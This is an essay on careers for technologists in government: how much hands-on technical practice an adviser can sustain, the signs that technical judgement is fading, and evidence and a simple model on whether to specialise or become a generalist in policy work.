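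Agencies can help technologists keep up their skills. The U.S. Digital Corps (2023) published accounts from its fellows, including a product designer who credits workshops, mentors and a group of other designers at her placement with improving her craft. She and other fellows also presented at an industry conference. The programme chose which accounts to publish, so they may not be typical. Workshops are no substitute for doing the work, but they show people what their peers elsewhere are using.

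A secondment or a spell in industry is the only one of the six that returns someone in a policy post to full-time technical work. It suits people on tours of duty, who may have to leave anyway. A permanent official has more to lose and should agree the terms of their return before leaving.

### What four hours a week can maintain

Suppose an adviser secures four protected hours a week for technical work, 46 weeks a year. That is 184 hours a year, or 10 per cent of their working time if they work 40 hours a week. They could spend one hour a week reading research papers and another reviewing a colleague's code or test design. The remaining 92 hours would be enough to reproduce three recent results, if each took about 30 hours.

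This could keep fundamentals in use and maintain technical judgement in one narrow subject, such as evaluating AI models for cyber risks. It could also give technologists a working familiarity with current tools. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, developers without AI learned enough about an unfamiliar library in 35 minutes to answer two-thirds of a quiz on it correctly, so an afternoon is enough to get started with a new library.

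An adviser with limited time for technical practice couldn't be as fluent as an engineer who spends ten times as long on technical work. That practice also wouldn't be enough to sustain a research career, take responsibility for a live system or stay up to date in several fields. An adviser who wanted a senior engineering job next would probably need a few months of full-time practice before the interviews.

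The estimate also depends on the sessions going ahead. If half of them are lost to urgent work, 92 hours are left, and the reproductions will probably be dropped first. Reproductions are better done in one four-hour block than in four separate hours, because much of a short session is spent remembering where the last one stopped.

How the adviser uses AI in those hours matters as much as their number, because an agent could reproduce all three results while the adviser did other work. In *Agentic Skill Decay*, Osmani (2026) advises newcomers to software to form a hypothesis before prompting, read the changes an agent makes, predict what might fail and sometimes solve the problem by hand. This is a practitioner's opinion, but the developers who learned most in Shen and Tamkin's trial had similar habits, and the advice would suit a returning engineer too.

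Parsons recommends maintaining a baseline knowledge of subjects outside the chosen specialism through regular reading, and studying a topic in depth only when a project requires it. This takes much less effort than trying to stay expert in everything.

### Signs that technical judgement has slipped

Officials can easily tell when they have lost hands-on skill, because their code doesn't run. But their technical judgement can decline without their noticing, because a plan seems better to them when they miss its flaws.

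Relying on vendors' summaries is an early sign that technical skills are fading. Parsons and colleagues examined a police force's use of licence plate cameras, starting with how the technology worked and what it meant that the system read plates correctly only 80 to 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, the cameras would misread 1,000 to 2,000 of every 10,000 plates. The group concluded that the police had misjudged the effect on privacy. An official who had accepted the supplier's description would have had no reason to work out how many plates would be misread.

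Another sign of fading skills is being unable to question the design of a test. When a report says a model is safe, an official with sound judgement will ask how many cases the testers tried, what they compared the results with, how hard they tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what result would have counted as a failure. Someone who asks only about the publication date and the press release has probably lost touch with the technical work. The same is probably true of someone who keeps citing the same examples from their last technical job, or who can't say what evidence would change their mind.

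Work done with AI can make an official's own technical skills look stronger than they are. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in an experiment with logic puzzles that people's results while using AI overstated how well they later did alone. A fairer check is for the official to list the three weakest points of a new evaluation report without AI, then compare them with a list from a colleague who still runs such tests. If the official can't understand a serious flaw on the colleague's list even after an explanation, they shouldn't be the only technical reviewer of the next report.

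## Who should specialise, who should become a generalist, and when?

An adviser who sets aside four hours a week for technical work spends the other thirty-six mostly on policy work. The value of that split depends largely on the adviser's next job. British officials have long argued over a similar question, but they use "specialist" in more than one sense. An engineer can specialise in a technical skill, such as testing AI models, in a policy subject, such as export controls, or in the workings of government. An argument for specialising in one of these may not apply to the others.

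### The case for policy craft

Policy craft takes years to learn, and technical work in government often fails without it. Grama and Thomas describe a panel at the Institute for Government where Tamara Finkelstein, head of the civil service's policy profession, said that so-called generalists have always had particular skills. They know how Parliament works, what ministers need and how to find a way through a complicated institution. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, agreed that policy can be a professional specialism. Aaron Maniam of the Blavatnik School of Government said that Singapore's senior administrators may look like generalists but are "specialists in the business of government". On this view, an engineer who spends two years in meetings is acquiring a different kind of expertise.

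The same panel raised the main objection, which is that policy officials change posts so often, especially at senior levels, that many never learn a subject properly or get to know the experts in it. Singapore now keeps its top officials in post for longer, and Maniam said the people who deal with them have loved the change. Finkelstein added that learning on the job is not enough. An engineer who gives up coding for several short policy posts could therefore lose their technical skills without properly learning policy work.

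### The case for depth

A technologist with deep knowledge of one subject gives an office expertise its other staff lack. TechCongress' *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy?*, published in December 2025, advises newcomers to commit early to one policy area that is narrow enough to act on but broad enough to stay relevant. They can add others later. Emmy Ly, a former security engineer, wrote the piece as a communications intern after talking to congressional staff and think tank researchers, so the advice is second-hand.

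Ly uses "niche" to mean a policy area such as AI or cybersecurity, and she expects people to develop one by reading and writing. An engineer could follow her advice fully without ever coding again.

Specialising also has risks. Grama and Thomas warn that officials who move too little can lose flexibility and the ability to see how problems connect. Maniam thinks some turnover discourages officials from protecting their own area's interests. A narrow expert also depends on the subject staying on the agenda. Someone who knows only chip export controls has much less to offer if the government drops those controls.

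These two cases conflict less than they seem to, because both support keeping an official on one subject for several years while they learn how government works. Neither gives a policy adviser much reason to keep coding, so the argument for hands-on skill has to rest on the jobs the adviser might want afterwards.

### What happens to specialists' careers

The best study of specialisation inside a government is Ferguson and Hasan's *Specialization and Career Dynamics* (2013). They followed more than 4,000 officers who joined the Indian Administrative Service, India's elite civil service, between 1974 and 2008. Officers whose experience was concentrated in fewer areas won more promotions at every stage of their careers.

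In most workplaces, the effect of a person's mix of jobs is hard to isolate because ambitious people choose their own mix. Indian officers did not choose their postings, and the service recruits people of similar ability. *To Succeed, Should You Specialize?* (Social Science Space, 2013) argues that the service's structure rules out self-selection. The result is therefore stronger evidence than a survey of successful officials would be, although it concerns promotion rather than how well officers did their jobs.

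Ferguson and Hasan also compared the skills officers had acquired with the jobs they moved up to. Late in their careers, specialists were rewarded for what they knew, but early on they were often promoted to jobs outside their speciality, which suggests that their superiors took a focused record as a sign of general ability. In an article about the study for Stanford's business school (Eule, 2013), Ferguson said that with someone who moves around a lot "you can't tell if they're good at everything or bad at everything".

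Specialisation had a less consistent effect in the drug industry. In *Dynamic Demands Versus Durable Skills*, Chattopadhyay, Won and Bidwell (2026) matched the patent applications of 945 pharmaceutical inventors with their LinkedIn profiles. They scored each inventor's specialisation by adding up the squared shares of their applications in each technology class. An inventor who worked in only one class scores 1, and one who split their work evenly between two scores 0.5.

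Among scientists, a specialisation score one standard deviation (0.21) higher was associated with a 13.9 per cent higher rate of promotion and a 24.2 per cent higher chance of a first management job. Among managers, the same increase was associated with a 6.5 per cent lower chance of further promotion. Chattopadhyay and colleagues think companies promote the best scientists, who tend to be specialists, into jobs that are largely about coordinating other people's work. Inventors with broader experience had worked with colleagues from more fields, and managers with more varied collaborators did better.

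Many specialists tried to broaden their work after becoming managers, but their promotion prospects still correlated with how specialised they had been beforehand, and later changes made no clear difference. An unmeasured trait such as ambition might explain part of these correlations, but they suggest that a researcher who wants to manage should broaden out before taking the job.

The Indian and pharmaceutical results are compatible if specialisation helps only while the work stays similar. The Indian officers were administrators throughout, but the inventors' work changed when they became managers. An official who spends a career on health policy is like the Indian officers, and an engineer who starts to run a team is like the inventors.

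The scarcity of a skill matters too. Freeman News' *It pays to be well rounded* covers a study by Merluzzi and Phillips, who found that MBA graduates with focused profiles did worse in investment banking. Merluzzi says a focused CV can still help where specialists are rare or employers know little about a candidate's ability. By her reasoning, technical depth would make someone stand out in a congressional office, where engineers are rare, while policy skills might do so at the AI Security Institute, where engineers are common.

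### Do technical experts make better bosses?

*Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) used American and British surveys to study how supervisors' competence relates to their workers' job satisfaction. In one analysis of about 27,000 responses, young Americans rated their supervisor's competence at the job on a four-point scale. Each one-point increase in that rating was associated with about 0.3 points more job satisfaction, also on a four-point scale. Among people who stayed in the same job and workplace while their rating of the supervisor changed, each one-point increase was associated with about 0.12 points more satisfaction.

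In the British survey, about 1,600 workers rated how true it was that their supervisor could do their job if they were away, which is closer to a measure of hands-on skill. Those who said it was very true were about 0.4 points more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than those who said it was not true at all. Workers also rated whether their supervisor knew the supervisor's own job well. With both ratings in the same analysis, the gap for being able to do the worker's job shrank to less than 0.2 points, while the gap for supervisors knowing their own job was more than 0.8 points.

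An engineer who becomes a manager may therefore help the team more by learning to manage than by staying able to take over anyone's code. Artz and colleagues measured workers' satisfaction, not the quality of their work, and did not assign bosses at random. Satisfied workers may also rate their bosses more generously, although the results barely changed when the researchers controlled for how friendly people found their co-workers. The researchers did not test whether a technical team in government performs better under an engineer.

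### Where fellows end up

By the end of 2025, TechCongress had placed 130 fellows in Congress, and 35 of them (about 27 per cent) had become congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers*. Some of the other 95 may have gone to agencies, think tanks or universities rather than back to engineering.

The figure can't show whether staying in policy is the better choice, because TechCongress selects people who are already interested in policy. According to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, the programme wants to know what drives applicants to work in Congress and how they would use the fellowship in their careers. It has also accepted journalists, economists and public health researchers, so some of the 35 may never have had a coding career to give up.

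A fair test would compare fellows with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place. It would also need a definition of a good outcome. TechCongress wants to build a lasting supply of technologists for Congress, so it counts a staff job as a success. A fellow who went back to a software company and used what she had learned about privacy law might be just as pleased as one who took a staff job.

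Horizon's alumni pose the same problem. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* notes that Horizon offers tailored career support and publishes guides to working in technology policy. A programme that chooses people for policy work and then helps them find it will probably have many alumni in policy jobs, whether or not they would have done better elsewhere.

### Comparing two paths

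Simple arithmetic from *Firm-Specific Human Capital* (Lazear, 2003) shows how the next job affects whether it is better to specialise or generalise. Lazear wanted to explain why people often lose pay when they change employers. He describes a start-up selling tax software, whose managers need to know some tax law, economics and Java programming. Many firms want each of these skills, but hardly any want all three in the same proportions, so a manager who leaves will probably find a job that uses only part of what they know.

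For a technologist in government, the two skills are technical skill (T) and policy craft (P). A person's value in a job is wT + (1 − w)P, where w is the weight of technical skill in that job, between 0 and 1. The weight might be 0.8 for an evaluator and 0.3 for an adviser.

Suppose an engineer can spend two years on one of two paths. Path A mixes technical and policy work and leaves her with T = 7 and P = 5. Path B is nearly all technical and leaves her with T = 8.5 and P = 3. The numbers are invented.

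| Technical weight of the next job | Path A (mixed) | Path B (technical) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.57 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 4.65 |

On Path A, she gives up 1.5 points of technical skill and gains 2 points of policy craft. If w is the weight on technical skill, the loss and gain are equal when 1.5w = 2(1 − w), so w is about 0.57. If technical skill has a higher weight than that, she should have stayed technical.

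She won't know her next job when she chooses, so in Lazear's model she trains for an average of the job she has and the jobs she might move to, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose her present job has a weight of 0.3 and the jobs she could get elsewhere average 0.8. If she has a one-in-four chance of staying, the weight to plan for is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.8, or about 0.68, and path B is better. If she has a three-in-four chance, it is about 0.43, and path A is better. The two paths are equally good when the chance of staying is about 46 per cent.

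The model leaves out minimum requirements. At a weight of 0.5, path A scores higher, 6 to 5.75, but if the employer's coding test requires a T of 8, only someone from path B will get an offer. Advisory posts can have minimums too. At a weight of 0.6, path B scores slightly higher, 6.3 to 6.2, but an employer that requires a P of 4 would still turn down someone from that path.

It also leaves out how hard it is to go back to technical work. Khan says many TechCongress fellows arrive with no government experience, so an engineer can start on policy fairly late. Software companies will probably be less willing to hire someone who hasn't coded for four years. This is a reason to stay technical early on when the two paths look about equal.

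The number of suitable employers also matters. In Lazear's model, people lose less by moving when there are more jobs available, because they can find one closer to their own mix of skills. A person who can both test AI models and brief ministers may be valuable to a few institutions, while other employers may not know how to use that combination. *The Two Faces of Worker Specialization* (Bárány and Holzheu, 2025) found a similar trade-off among American and French workers who lost their jobs when firms closed. Those from occupations with unusual mixes of skills took longer to find work but started on higher pay.

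### An early-career engineer on a two-year term

This engineer should put hands-on skill first, because she will probably need it to get her next job. The Indian study also suggests that a focused record helps most people early on, even when they later do something else. An employer can easily understand why someone who has spent two years on cloud security is applying for a cloud security job.

A technologist still needs some policy skills, and one way to learn them is to follow a single decision from start to finish. For example, she could sit in on a software purchase from the first draft of the requirements to the signed contract. That would teach her more about why projects stall than a dozen unrelated meetings, and would take far less time than becoming a policy specialist.

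The answer would change if she had a realistic prospect of a permanent policy job, particularly one she thinks she would probably take, or if she found that she prefers the meetings to the code. If contractors turn out to write all the software, she should ask for a different project or start looking for another job before the term ends.

### A senior researcher at an evaluation institute

A senior researcher should usually stay technical but broaden their expertise, as Irving did at AISI. The pharmaceutical study suggests doing this before becoming a manager. Someone who has spent five years testing models for cyber risks might then work on the statistics of evaluations or join a biology team's project, gaining both knowledge and colleagues in other fields.

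This researcher also needs enough policy skill to get results used, which includes knowing who will read a report, what decision it could affect and when that decision is due. Moving fully into policy would usually lose more than it gained, because the institute can hire an experienced official more easily than it can replace a leading researcher, and the researcher could lose a large part of their pay.

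The answer changes if good research keeps failing to influence anyone. If an institute has twenty strong evaluators but nobody who can explain their findings to a minister, it may gain more from one of them learning to do so than from another experiment. The answer also changes if the researcher wants to run the organisation, because budgets, hiring and negotiation take up most of that job. They should then ask to manage a small budget or a cross-government project now, while still doing research.

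### A fellow offered a permanent policy job

A fellow who wants to work on policy for several years should generally take the job and stop trying to stay ready for coding interviews. The time they set aside for technical skills is better spent on developing technical judgement in one subject, which they will use in the new job. Before accepting, they should find out whether the job will let them focus on one subject.

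The five jobs that TechCongress announced for its 2025 fellows vary widely in breadth. The House Foreign Affairs Committee post covers technology export controls, technical standards and internet freedom. The Senate Homeland Security Committee post covers emerging technologies, technology procurement and cybersecurity. One of the three posts in members' offices is almost as focused, but another combines emerging technologies with labour, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection and telecommunications. Someone who wants to remain an expert would probably do better on a committee, though five jobs are too few to establish a rule.

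The fellow should reconsider if they expect to want an engineering job within two or three years. A "permanent" job can also be insecure, since an aide in a member's office can lose it when the member loses an election, and House members face one every two years. If the fellow thinks the chance of still being there in three years is well under half, they should keep up enough hands-on skill to leave, or negotiate with a technical employer before turning down its offer.
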